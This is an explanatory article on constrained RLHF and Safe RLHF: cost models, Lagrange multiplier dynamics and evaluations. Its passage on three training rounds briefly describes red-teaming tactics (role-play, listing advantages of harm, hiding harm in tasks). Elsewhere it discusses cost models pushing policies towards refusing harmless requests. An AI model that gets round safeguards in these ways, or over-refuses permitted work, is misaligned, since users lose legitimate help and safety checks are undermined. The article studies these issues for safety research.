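# Constrained RLHF and dynamic reward shaping for language models under safety constraints

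## What is constrained RLHF, and why is one reward not enough?

Constrained reinforcement learning from human feedback (constrained RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a separate measure of harm under a set limit. It is a variant of ordinary RLHF, the technique behind the first release of ChatGPT, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Ordinary RLHF combines those judgements into a single score. Constrained RLHF keeps separate scores for helpfulness and harm, and training maximizes the helpfulness score but only has to hold the harm score below the limit. Dynamic reward shaping is a related but looser term for changing the weights on several training signals during training instead of keeping them fixed.

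In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University combined RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning, which they believed no one had done before. They used a 7-billion-parameter model. Most experiments since have used models of that size or smaller, well below the size of the leading commercial systems.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, written π(y | x), and training changes the policy so that good responses become more probable. Because nobody can write down a formula for "good", RLHF builds its training signal from people's judgments about which of two responses is better.

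Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. They then train a reward model on annotators' comparisons of responses. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Finally, the language model being trained, called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, which includes stages such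 as reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers.

The bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model predicts that annotators will prefer each one half the time. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points to 95%. Developers fit the model by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the pairs that annotators labelled. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding five points to every score would change no prediction, and a reward of 2 means nothing on its own. A safety limit needs a scale with a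 meaningful zero, so designers have to build one into the model that scores harm.

The policy does not simply maximise the reward. The usual objective is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts from a dataset and responses from the policy. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from which training starts. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy: it is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, and it is zero when the two agree. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, this penalty keeps the policy near the region where developers trained the reward model and where the language is known to be sound. Without it, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong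 about them.

The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

This policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. A smaller β makes the factor grow faster. There are too many possible responses to compute this policy directly, so developers approximate it, often with one of three algorithms.

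- **PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) samples responses and makes those more likely that score better than a second network, the value model, predicted. It clips each update, so that one batch of responses cannot move the policy far.
- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) does without the value model and samples a group of responses to the same prompt. Responses that score above the group's average become more likely, and those below it less likely.
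- **DPO** (direct preference optimisation) uses the exact solution above to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities, so that it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains on the preference pairs directly, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

### One prompt, two rankings

Dai and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single score using a prompt that asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and points out the legal risks. Response B follows the instruction more completely and is better structured, so it is more helpful than A but also more harmful.

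Now suppose an annotator may give only one label. She has to decide how much help is worth how much harm, but the label doesn't show how she weighed them. Another annotator may see both answers exactly as she does and still choose differently because he weighs the two qualities differently. If the annotators split evenly, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the refusal and the murder advice the same score. If they split 70 to 30, the majority's choice scores about 0.85 higher. In both cases, the result depends on how this group weighed help against harm for this prompt, and no later stage of training can separate the two. Nor can anyone impose a limit on harm, since nothing in the system measures harm by itself. A developer could tell annotators to put safety first, but changing that priority after labelling would require new labels.

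Some evidence suggests that the mixing also makes the labels worse. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label responses from their first round of training in two ways, with separate questions about helpfulness and safety and with one overall preference. Annotators agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but 61.65% on overall preference. In spot checks of a tenth of the data, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels and fewer than 80% of the combined ones. A model they trained with PPO on the combined labels became clearly more helpful, but its gain in harmlessness was much smaller than that of the model trained on separate labels. The gaps in agreement are modest and come from one team's crowdworkers. The two models also differed in both labels and training method, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the labels alone contributed.

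### The constrained problem

Separate labels make it possible to train two models: the reward model r for helpfulness, and a cost model c, whose score is above zero for harmful responses and below zero for safe ones. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, write the resulting problem as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

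The goal of constrained RLHF is to find the policy with the highest average reward, after subtracting a penalty for diverging from the reference policy, while keeping average cost at or below the threshold τ. Without the cost constraint, this is ordinary RLHF.

Dai and colleagues state the problem without the KL term and write the limit as E[c(x, y)] + d ≤ 0, so their d is −τ. They first required a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt, but reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) calls this relaxed version, which many researchers now solve, the "constrained alignment problem". Other researchers impose several limits at once. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026)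 has one primary objective and sets a minimum performance threshold for each further preference.

The form of the problem is much older than language models. A Markov decision process describes an agent that is in some state s, takes an action a, collects a reward and moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The return J(π) of a policy is its expected total reward, in which a factor γ below one discounts later rewards. A constrained Markov decision process adds cost functions c₁, …, c_m, each with its own limit d₁, …, d_m. Every cost has a return of its own:

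J_cᵢ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)].

The feasible set contains the policies that respect every limit. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, who applied the framework to simulated robots, define it as

Π_C = {π : J_cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i},

and the task is to find the policy in Π_C with the highest J(π). Two consequences of this definition are easy to overlook. A policy outside the set is not a candidate, however large its reward. Inside the set, cost plays no part in the ranking, so a policy that sits exactly at the limit beats a much safer one if its reward is slightly higher.

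In Lambert's formulation, RLHF is a one-step decision process. The prompt is the state, the complete response is the action, and the episode then ends. The sum over time therefore has a single term, the discount drops out, and J_c(π) becomes the expected cost E[c(x, y)]. The range of costs also differs from the robotics tradition. *CSPO* (2026), a recent method for control problems, allows only costs of zero or more, whereas the cost models for language give safe responses negative scores, which lower the average.

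The feasible set can also be empty if no policy is safe enough for the chosen threshold. Chittepu and colleagues rule this out by assuming that at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below τ. A policy inside the set may still cause harm in use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents constrained training as a way to make violations rarer, with run-time monitoring and safeguards to catch the rest.

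### Choosing a limit instead of a weight

A simpler way to use two scores is to choose a weight w before training, combine the scores as r(x, y) − w · c(x, y), and run ordinary RLHF on the result. Why use a constraint instead?

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning, was released with an example of why one reward is not enough. A self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets that rate. OpenAI listed combining constrained reinforcement learning with human preferences as an open problem, and Safe RLHF took it up four years later.

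An invented example illustrates this with numbers. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and β = 1. The refusal has reward 0 and cost −1; the dangerous answer has reward 2 and cost +1. By the exact solution given earlier, plain RLHF produces the dangerous answer 88% of the time. Subtracting the cost with weight 1 lowers this to 50%, weight 2 to 12% and weight 3 to 2%. Someone who will tolerate 10% has to find the right weight, about 2.1. If a new reward model then assigns the dangerous answer a reward of 4 instead of 2, the same weight produces that answer 45% of the time. Limiting the expected cost to −0.8 instead gives 10% in both cases, and the training procedure finds the weight (2.1 before, 3.1 now). The limit fixes the rate here because there are only two cost values. Real cost scores vary, so the same average can correspond to quite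 different rates of harm.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* for using constraints instead of fixed penalties in deep learning. They object that a penalty weight has no meaning of its own, so people find it by trial and error, and every trial is a full training run. In one of their examples, finding a penalty that removed half of a network's parameters took seven runs, while a constrained method can do it in one. They also argue that constraints make developers more accountable, because relaxing a stated limit visibly changes the specification, while lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement but passes for routine tuning. A language model that should never produce unsafe responses may then produce a few in exchange for slightly more helpfulness, although nobody stated that trade-off.

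The argument for constraints covers only requirements that are not negotiable. Where safety is one preference among several, a weighted sum may be the better choice. A constraint that holds on training data may also fail on new data. In theory, the difference between the two approaches is small. Chittepu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the constrained problem can be solved by finding a single number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and then maximising r − λc with the usual KL penalty. A weighted sum that used the correct λ from the start would therefore produce the same policy. However, the proof assumes that the policy's probabilities can be chosen freely. Ramirez and colleagues point out that the equivalence can fail in non-convex problems, and training a neural network is a non-convex problem.

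### Three meanings of "reward shaping"

Papers on this subject use "reward shaping" in different senses, and the oldest has nearly the opposite purpose to a safety penalty. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studied bonuses that help an agent learn without changing what it should end up doing. Potential-based shaping does this by assigning a number Φ(s) to each state and giving the agent a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Over an episode, what the agent gains on entering each state cancels with what it loses on leaving. This leaves only −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state, and the agent can't influence that. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

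Other bonuses carry no such guarantee. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle and received a reward for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop, collecting the reward indefinitely. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that, apart from rescaling the reward, potential-based bonuses are the only changes with this guarantee unless one knows more about the environment. Practitioners also use the term "reward shaping" for other bonuses. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on direct bonuses without the guarantee.

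Dai and colleagues use "reward shaping" for the subtraction r − νc with the ratio ν fixed throughout training. They cite the 1999 paper for the term, but their penalty is not potential-based, so "fixed weighting" is a clearer name. Dynamic weighting is any rule that changes the ratio between training signals during training. The main example here is the Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it. Ramirez and colleagues observe that fixed weighting is the special case in which the multiplier's step size is zero, so it keeps its starting value. Other dynamic rules don't use a limit and respond to something else, such as how fast each score is improving.

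A potential-based bonus could not change which response scores higher on the prompt about the serial killer. With one response per episode and the customary potential of zero at the end, the whole bonus is −Φ(x). This depends only on the prompt, so it shifts the scores of the refusal and the murder advice by the same amount. A safety penalty has to depend on the response, because its purpose is to change which policy is best. The reward model for helpfulness scores the fuller answer higher, and a penalty that preserved that ranking would be useless. The penalty should change nothing only when the policy that maximises reward already meets the limit, in which case the correct multiplier is zero.

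## How is a safety requirement turned into a number?

Safe RLHF gets the number from a cost model, which Dai and colleagues built from a language model in the same way as their reward model. To train it, they needed people to judge harm separately from helpfulness, which crowdworkers found difficult at first.

### Labels and rankings

Annotators first checked each prompt-response pair against 14 categories of harm. The list includes violence, financial crime, self-harm and child abuse, but also lying, vulgar language and discussion of divisive political topics. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. Annotators then ranked two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

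The safety label records whether a response is safe, and the harmlessness ranking records which of two responses is less harmful. Instructions for making a bomb are worse than a crude insult, but both get the same label, so the difference appears only in the ranking. The ranking doesn't show whether the less harmful response is acceptable, since both may be safe or both harmful.

The team wrote one guide for the labels and another for the rankings. About 200 people applied to be annotators, and 70 passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers. Even so, the annotators agreed with one another on safety only about two-thirds of the time. The cost model reflects this disagreement, as well as the researchers' choice of categories. If they had not counted political controversy as a harm, some responses would have received different scores.

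### Why the scale needs a zero

An ordinary reward model learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so its scores for different prompts may not be comparable. Two answers about becoming a serial killer might both score higher than two answers to a request for a cake recipe, even if the model ranks each pair correctly. A limit on the average score across prompts would then be meaningless.

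Dai and colleagues fix the scale by adding the safety labels to the training loss:

L_C = −E[log σ(c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l))] − E[log σ(s_w · c(x, y_w)) + log σ(s_l · c(x, y_l))].

Annotators ranked response y_w as more harmful than y_l. The label s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the standard Bradley-Terry comparison, applied to harm. The second is a classification term that grows when a score falls on the wrong side of zero.

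Suppose the refusal has a cost of −1 and the murder advice a cost of +1. The comparison term is 0.13 and the classification term 0.63, so the loss is about 0.75. If both costs rise by three points, the comparison term stays at 0.13 because the difference is the same, but the refusal now has a cost of +2 despite its "safe" label. The classification term rises to 2.15 and the loss to 2.27, so training will push the costs back down.

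The classification term can also be read as a comparison between y and a hypothetical response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and harmful and so has a cost of zero. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that y is more harmful than y₀ is σ(c(x, y) − 0), or σ(c(x, y)). A "harmful" label counts as a comparison in which y was the more harmful of the two, and a "safe" label as one in which y₀ was.

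The cost model gives a response with a cost of 0 a 50% chance of being harmful. At +2 the chance is 88%, and at −3 it is about 5%. Dai and colleagues set the threshold for the average cost at 0 in their first round of training and at −3 in the next two. A few very low scores can pull the average down, so an average of −3 doesn't mean that 5% of responses are harmful.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their example, annotators label two responses safe but rank the second as slightly more harmful. The first has a cost of −0.9. Each comparison raises the second response's cost, and each label lowers it. Five responses form ten pairs but have only five labels, which gives two comparisons per label. At that ratio, the loss is lowest when the second response has a cost of about +0.1, so the model would classify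 a safe response as harmful.

But the loss above includes both labels every time a pair appears, so the number of label terms grows as fast as the number of comparisons. With one label per comparison, the same calculation gives −0.45, which is on the safe side of zero. The comparisons move this response's score closer to zero than its label alone would, which leaves less room for error, but the example doesn't show that they move it past zero.

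### What a 15% error rate means

Dai and colleagues measured their cost models on held-out data in two ways. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs the model orders as the annotators did. Classification accuracy is the share of responses whose score has the right sign. They trained the "unified" model on data from all three rounds and used it only for evaluation.

| Cost model | Ranking accuracy | Classification accuracy |
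|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 74.47% | 95.62% |
| Round 2 | 76.07% | 84.54% |
| Round 3 | 74.17% | 85.88% |
| Unified | 70.44% | 85.83% |

The ranking figures may be close to the best possible with these labels. If the 66.53% agreement on safety applies to rankings, and annotators make independent mistakes at the same rate, each annotator ranks a pair correctly about 79% of the time. Even a perfect model would then match an annotator's ranking on only about 79% of pairs.

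The fall in classification accuracy after the first round matters more for a constraint, because the threshold depends on where zero lies. Either of two changes could explain the drop. From the second round on, the researchers added prompts they had written to break the current model. The responses also came from a model that had already been through safety training, so the harmful ones may have been less obvious.

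If a cost model's error rate stays the same as the policy becomes safer, more of its flags are wrong. Suppose it misjudges 15% of both safe and harmful responses, and 100 of a policy's 1,000 responses are harmful. The cost model misses 15 of those and wrongly flags 135 of the 900 safe ones. If training reduces the number of harmful responses to 20, the model misses 3 and wrongly flags 147. About nine in ten of the responses that training discourages as harmful are then harmless, and the policy may lower its cost by avoiding whole subjects.

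The constraint also can't act on harm that the cost model misses. The 15% error rate comes from responses collected before that round of reinforcement learning. Training then makes low-cost responses more likely, including harmful ones that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, so the error rate on the new policy's responses can be higher. Collecting new labels in every round limits this problem. Despite these errors, the share of test prompts with responses that human evaluators judged harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model to 2.45% after three rounds.

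### Keywords and false alarms

Pandit and colleagues report much larger errors. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response says that nobody can do it without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. A human reviewer labelled the response safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model gave it a score of 0.80, which the researchers count as unsafe. The model also gave 0.70 to a refusal that described social engineering as dangerous and unethical. They conclude that the cost model's scores depend on alarming words and not on what the response means.

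They also used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. A good model answers the harmless prompts and refuses the harmful ones. Human reviewers approved 221 of the Safe RLHF model's responses to the harmless prompts and 179 of its responses to the harmful ones, while its cost model approved 18 and 14. The cost model rejected 93% of the responses in each group, so keywords in the harmless prompts can't fully explain the rejections.

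In another test, Pandit and colleagues ran the cost model on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data. It flagged all 534 harmful responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 57.8%, against the 85.83% that Dai and colleagues report for their unified model. The reason for the gap is unclear, though a misplaced cut-off could produce this pattern even if the model ranked the responses well. Pandit and colleagues were comparing it with their own cost model, so their result needs independent confirmation. If they are right, a limit of zero is far stricter than it looks, and much of the penalty falls on harmless answers.

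These errors can affect published evaluations as well as training, because other researchers use the same cost model as a judge. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) reverses the sign of the model's score and reports the result as harmlessness. *SafeMath* (2026), a study of word problems with harmful content, scores each step of a solution and adds up the scores. This changes the meaning of zero, because harmless steps can offset a dangerous one. For example, ten harmless steps at −1 and one dangerous step at +5 total −5, which looks safe. *SafeMath* also had people check the responses to 200 problems.

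### Classifiers and written rules

A simpler cost signal would use only the safety labels. Dai and colleagues tried this by training a policy with a safety classifier's logits (its raw scores before conversion to probabilities). Harmlessness improved much less than with their cost model. They argue that the policy learns which way to improve from rankings, since labels only indicate whether it has met the limit.

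Pandit and colleagues found the opposite with a cost model trained on binary labels. When they replaced the original cost model in Safe RLHF's training procedure with theirs, the share of responses that people judged safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3%. But they also wrote and selected much of the training data themselves, so the improvement may come from better examples rather than from dropping the rankings.

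Developers can also write down the rules and have a language model grade each response, as in OpenAI's rule-based rewards. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) gives the grader a rubric with scores from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. The grader first decides whether the request is harmful, and treats it as safe if uncertain. A response with usable harmful information can score at most 0.30, and one with detailed instructions at most 0.10. A clear refusal of a harmful request scores at least 0.95, but an overcautious refusal of a harmless request scores only 0.50 to 0.70. Developers don't have to imagine a borderline response to set the scale, because the rubric defines each range in words.

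The grader still has to apply the rubric correctly. The same study tested 14 language models as graders, without special training, on BeaverTails, a dataset of responses with safety labels. Overall accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 82.0%, and many graders were much better on one kind of response than on the other:

| Grader | Safe responses | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83.9% | 80.7% |
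| LlamaGuard-8B | 96.6% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-L8B | 29.6% | 85.2% |

As a grader, LlamaGuard would pass nearly half of the harmful responses as safe, while the DeepSeek model would reject most of the harmless ones. Overall accuracy does not distinguish between these two kinds of error.

Grader accuracy had a surprisingly small effect in the study's own training method, which samples four responses to each prompt and uses the average and spread of their grades to decide how strongly to correct the policy. Replacing a 64.5% accurate grader with a 79.2% accurate one reduced a 1-billion-parameter model's harmfulness score only from 37.3 to 33.7. A method that relies directly on each grade may be more sensitive to grading errors.

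Someone has to rewrite a fixed rubric for every new setting. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) instead trains a model that takes a written description of the safety rules as part of its input, so the same response can score differently under different rules. Training on varied sets of rules helped most with rules the model had not seen before, and examples graded by severity helped most with calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Poor calibration puts a safety limit in the wrong place, for example if a third of the responses with a predicted 5% risk turn out to be harmful. In the study, the model was better calibrated than the alternatives, including judges that reason at length before giving a score. Those judges sometimes gave nearly the same probability to everything or were overconfident.

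### Learning the constraint from examples

Language models can also interpret safety rules for other kinds of agents. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) gives an agent rules in ordinary language and uses language models to work out the cost of its actions. An expert no longer has to program a cost function, but someone still has to know the rules and write them down.

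In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) try to learn the constraint from examples of good and bad behaviour. A bad example in a conversation might be a reply that insults the user or reveals private information. They tested the idea in a much simpler setting, a five-by-five grid where the agent reads sentences such as "You are in room (2, 1)" and chooses a direction. In good examples the agent reaches the goal safely, and in bad ones it enters a danger zone. They train the cost function to give every action in a good example a value of 0 and every action in a bad example a value of 1, so a harmless step on the way to a danger zone can also be scored as dangerous.

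After 100 rounds of training, the researchers added a second danger zone and supplied new examples. The agent then entered danger zones an average of 1.52 times per attempt, compared with 2.59 for an agent without a constraint and 1.86 for one with a hand-written constraint. The results varied widely between runs, and all three agents reached the goal safely in fewer than a quarter of attempts. The experiment used a fixed penalty weight of 0.5 instead of a limit on cost. The method is meant to learn constraints in natural language, but here it learned a table of probabilities that nobody could read as a rule.

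In a second version, the researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, and recorded no violations. But this version reached the goal safely in only 20% of attempts, while the version with the hand-written constraint did so in 90%, with very few violations. An agent that rarely gets near the goal can avoid danger zones without having learned where they are.

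## How does the Lagrange multiplier adjust the penalty during training?

Training requires a weight on the cost, in addition to a cost model and a threshold. Safe RLHF adjusts this weight, the Lagrange multiplier λ, while training the policy.

### From a limit to a penalty

Let J_R(θ) be the average reward of a policy with parameters θ, and let J_C(θ) be its average cost minus the threshold. A positive J_C means that the policy is over the limit, and a negative J_C means that it has room to spare. Dai and colleagues rewrite the constrained problem as

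min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of [−J_R(θ) + λ · J_C(θ)].

This is the same problem because the maximum over λ is infinite for any policy that breaks the limit. If J_C = +2, for example, raising λ always raises the value in the brackets. If J_C = −2, any positive λ lowers the value, so the maximum is at λ = 0 and only −J_R remains. Minimising over θ therefore excludes every policy that breaks the limit and selects the one with the highest reward from the rest.

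In practice λ can't jump to infinity, because an infinite penalty would completely outweigh the reward. Training instead uses the primal-dual method, which alternates between a small update to the policy with λ fixed and a small update to λ with the policy fixed. In the earlier example with a refusal and a dangerous answer, λ = 1 leaves the average cost 0.8 over the limit, so λ rises. It stops at about 2.1, where the policy just meets the limit.

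The policy can exceed the limit until λ is large enough to enforce it. That would be a serious problem for a robot learning in a real kitchen, but a language model in training has no users to harm, so the final policy is what matters.

### One training step

A Safe RLHF step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy generates two responses to each prompt at a sampling temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely words more likely than usual. The reward model and the cost model then score every complete response. Each score goes to the response's last token (a word or part of a word), and all earlier tokens get zero.

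Each token also carries part of the KL penalty, based on log(π/π_ref), which is positive when the policy made the token more likely than the reference policy would have. Ordinary RLHF multiplies this by β and subtracts it from the reward. Safe RLHF subtracts half from the reward and adds the other half to the cost:

r̂ = r − (β/2) · log(π/π_ref)

ĉ = c + (β/2) · log(π/π_ref).

The advantage is the gap between what happened and what PPO's value model predicted. With a constraint, there are two advantages, one for reward and one for cost. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual arrangement, in which one value model (or "critic") predicts future reward and another predicts future cost. Both advantages are calculated the same way, but training should favour actions with a high reward advantage and discourage those with a high cost advantage.

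Leaving aside PPO's clipping, the policy update follows the combined advantage

A = (A_r − λ · A_c) / (1 + λ).

Suppose a token in the murder advice has a reward advantage of +2 and a cost advantage of +1. At λ = 1 the combined advantage is +0.5, so the update makes the token more likely. The combined advantage falls to zero at λ = 2 and to −0.25 at λ = 3, where the update makes the token less likely.

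Dividing the combined objective by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing as λ rises. The weights on reward and cost become 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), which add up to one. At λ = 1 they are both 50%, and at λ = 9 they are 10% and 90%.

The division also explains why Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty. Combining the two adjusted signals gives

(r̂ − λĉ) / (1 + λ) = (r − λc) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) · log(π/π_ref).

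The KL penalty keeps the same weight, β/2, whatever λ is. If the whole penalty were in the reward, its weight would be β/(1 + λ), so a high λ would let the policy drift from the reference policy more easily.

A rising λ shifts weight from reward to cost, but as a side effect it also strengthens the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Multiplying the equation by 1 + λ shows that the coefficient on this penalty, relative to r − λc, is (1 + λ)β/2, which equals β at λ = 1 and 2β at λ = 3. In the textbook form of the constrained problem, β is fixed, so a rising λ only shifts weight from reward to cost.

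PPO then updates the policy, using a clip range of 10% to remove the incentive to change any token's probability by more than that in one update. Dai and colleagues added a term that trains the policy on ordinary instruction examples so that it doesn't lose general ability. They gave this term a weight of 8 in the first round of training, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. The last part of the step updates λ.

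### Tracing the multiplier by hand

The rule for λ is

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · J_C,

where α is a step size. It comes from ordinary gradient ascent on λ · J_C, with ln λ as the variable instead of λ. The slope of λ · J_C with respect to ln λ is λ · J_C, which is where the extra factor of λ comes from. Working with the logarithm also keeps λ above zero automatically.

Suppose λ = 1, α = 0.1, and the policy is 4 points over the limit, then 1 over, then 3 under.

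| Step | J_C | λ in the policy update | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| 2 | +1 | 1.49 | 1.73 |
| 3 | −3 | 1.73 | 1.03 |

In step 1, ln λ rises from 0 to 0.4, so λ rises from 1 to about 1.49. In step 2 the violation is much smaller, but λ keeps rising because the policy is still over the limit. By step 3 the policy is well inside the limit, but the penalty is the heaviest so far, so the update pushes the policy further towards safety when this is least needed. λ falls only after that update.

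The multiplier λ lags behind the cost because it is a running total of past violations, so it peaks when the cost crosses the limit on its way down. The high penalty can then push the cost further below the limit than necessary. λ shrinks while the cost is below the limit, and may become too small to stop the cost from exceeding the limit again. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of control problems, describes such oscillations as intrinsic to traditional primal-dual methods.

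Dai and colleagues estimate J_C from a moving average of the cost model's scores, which lengthens the lag. If the average covers two batches, the three values above become +4, +2.5 and −1. The multiplier then goes to 1.49, 2.17 and finally 1.74, instead of 1.03, even though the latest batch was just as safe. But averaging also gives a single batch with unusually nasty prompts less influence on the penalty.

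In their experiment, Dai and colleagues used smaller step sizes than this example, with α = 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 in the other two. With α = 0.01 and a constant violation of +4, λ would take about eight steps to climb from 1 to 1.45. A small step size makes the multiplier fluctuate less but leaves the policy over the limit for longer.

Many methods use a simpler rule. The documentation for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives it in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* as

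λ_new = max(λ + η · J_C, 0),

where η is the step size. With η = 0.1 the same violations produce 1.4, 1.5 and 1.2, which is close to the trace above. The two rules behave very differently when λ is far from 1. Suppose the violation is +4 and both step sizes are 0.1. From λ = 0.1, the additive rule moves to 0.5 and the logarithmic rule only to 0.104. From λ = 5, the additive rule moves to 5.4 and the logarithmic rule to about 37. Even with the 0.04 that Dai and colleagues used, the logarithmic rule would go from 5 to 11 in one step.

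Under the logarithmic rule, a policy that has been safe for a long time could start producing a new kind of harmful output and receive almost no penalty for many training steps. Dai and colleagues limited this risk by resetting λ at the start of each of the three rounds, to 1, 0.5 and 1 respectively.

λ also rises and falls in real runs. In an experiment from *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, which used a version of DPO with a multiplier, λ increased while the cost was above the threshold and decreased once it was below. The run lasted only 20 steps and started from a model that had already been through safety training, so it provides little evidence about whether λ would have settled.

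### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues tested Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following version of Meta's LLaMA-7B. They chose it partly because it gives both safe and harmful answers to the same prompt, giving annotators contrasting answers to label. In each of three rounds, they generated responses with the latest model, collected labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then ran the training steps described above. Each round's final policy became the reference policy for the next, so the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved within a round but not over all three.

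The researchers used red-teaming, or attacking the current model to expose its weaknesses, to add 464 prompts in the second round and 636 in the third. Some attacks asked the model to play a role or to list the advantages of something harmful. Others hid the harm in a task, such as writing a program that judges government officials by race. In one case, the model from the first round refused to name an ideal murder weapon but then discussed suitable weapons.

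The training data changed as the model did. In the first round, both responses were harmful in 44% of the pairs that annotators compared. By the third round, this had dropped to 6%.

Besides measuring the fall in harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%, Dai and colleagues compared models using Elo scores, the rating system from chess, which they fitted to judgements of which model's answer was better. The final model's lead over Alpaca-7B was:

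| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| People | +363.86 | +237.98 |
| GPT-4 | +244.91 | +268.31 |

On the usual Elo scale, the final model's leads in the human ratings mean that people would prefer its answers about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Both scores rose, so the model didn't become safer just by being less helpful.

Dai and colleagues see the multiplier's effect in the third round. The model was already safe enough, and training mostly kept it that way while rewards improved, as one would expect if a low λ left most of the weight on helpfulness.

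But the before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier. Each round also added new labels, new scoring models, more training and, from the second round, the attack prompts, any of which could have made the model safer even with a fixed weight. Some of the test prompts also came from the researchers' own attacks, because they set aside a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Success on those doesn't show how the model would handle other people's attacks. The training also covered only single exchanges, so the results don't show what happens when a user keeps pushing over a long conversation.

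### Seven fixed weights

To test the multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained policies with the fixed combination r − νc, setting ν to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of Alpaca-7B, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but improved them less than Safe RLHF did.

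This is the study's most direct evidence that adjusting the weight helps, but it is fairly limited. It comes from one base model and one judge, GPT-4. GPT-4 broadly agreed with the human evaluators about the three rounds, but its estimate of the helpfulness gain was almost 120 Elo points lower than theirs, so its win rates aren't a perfect substitute for human ones.

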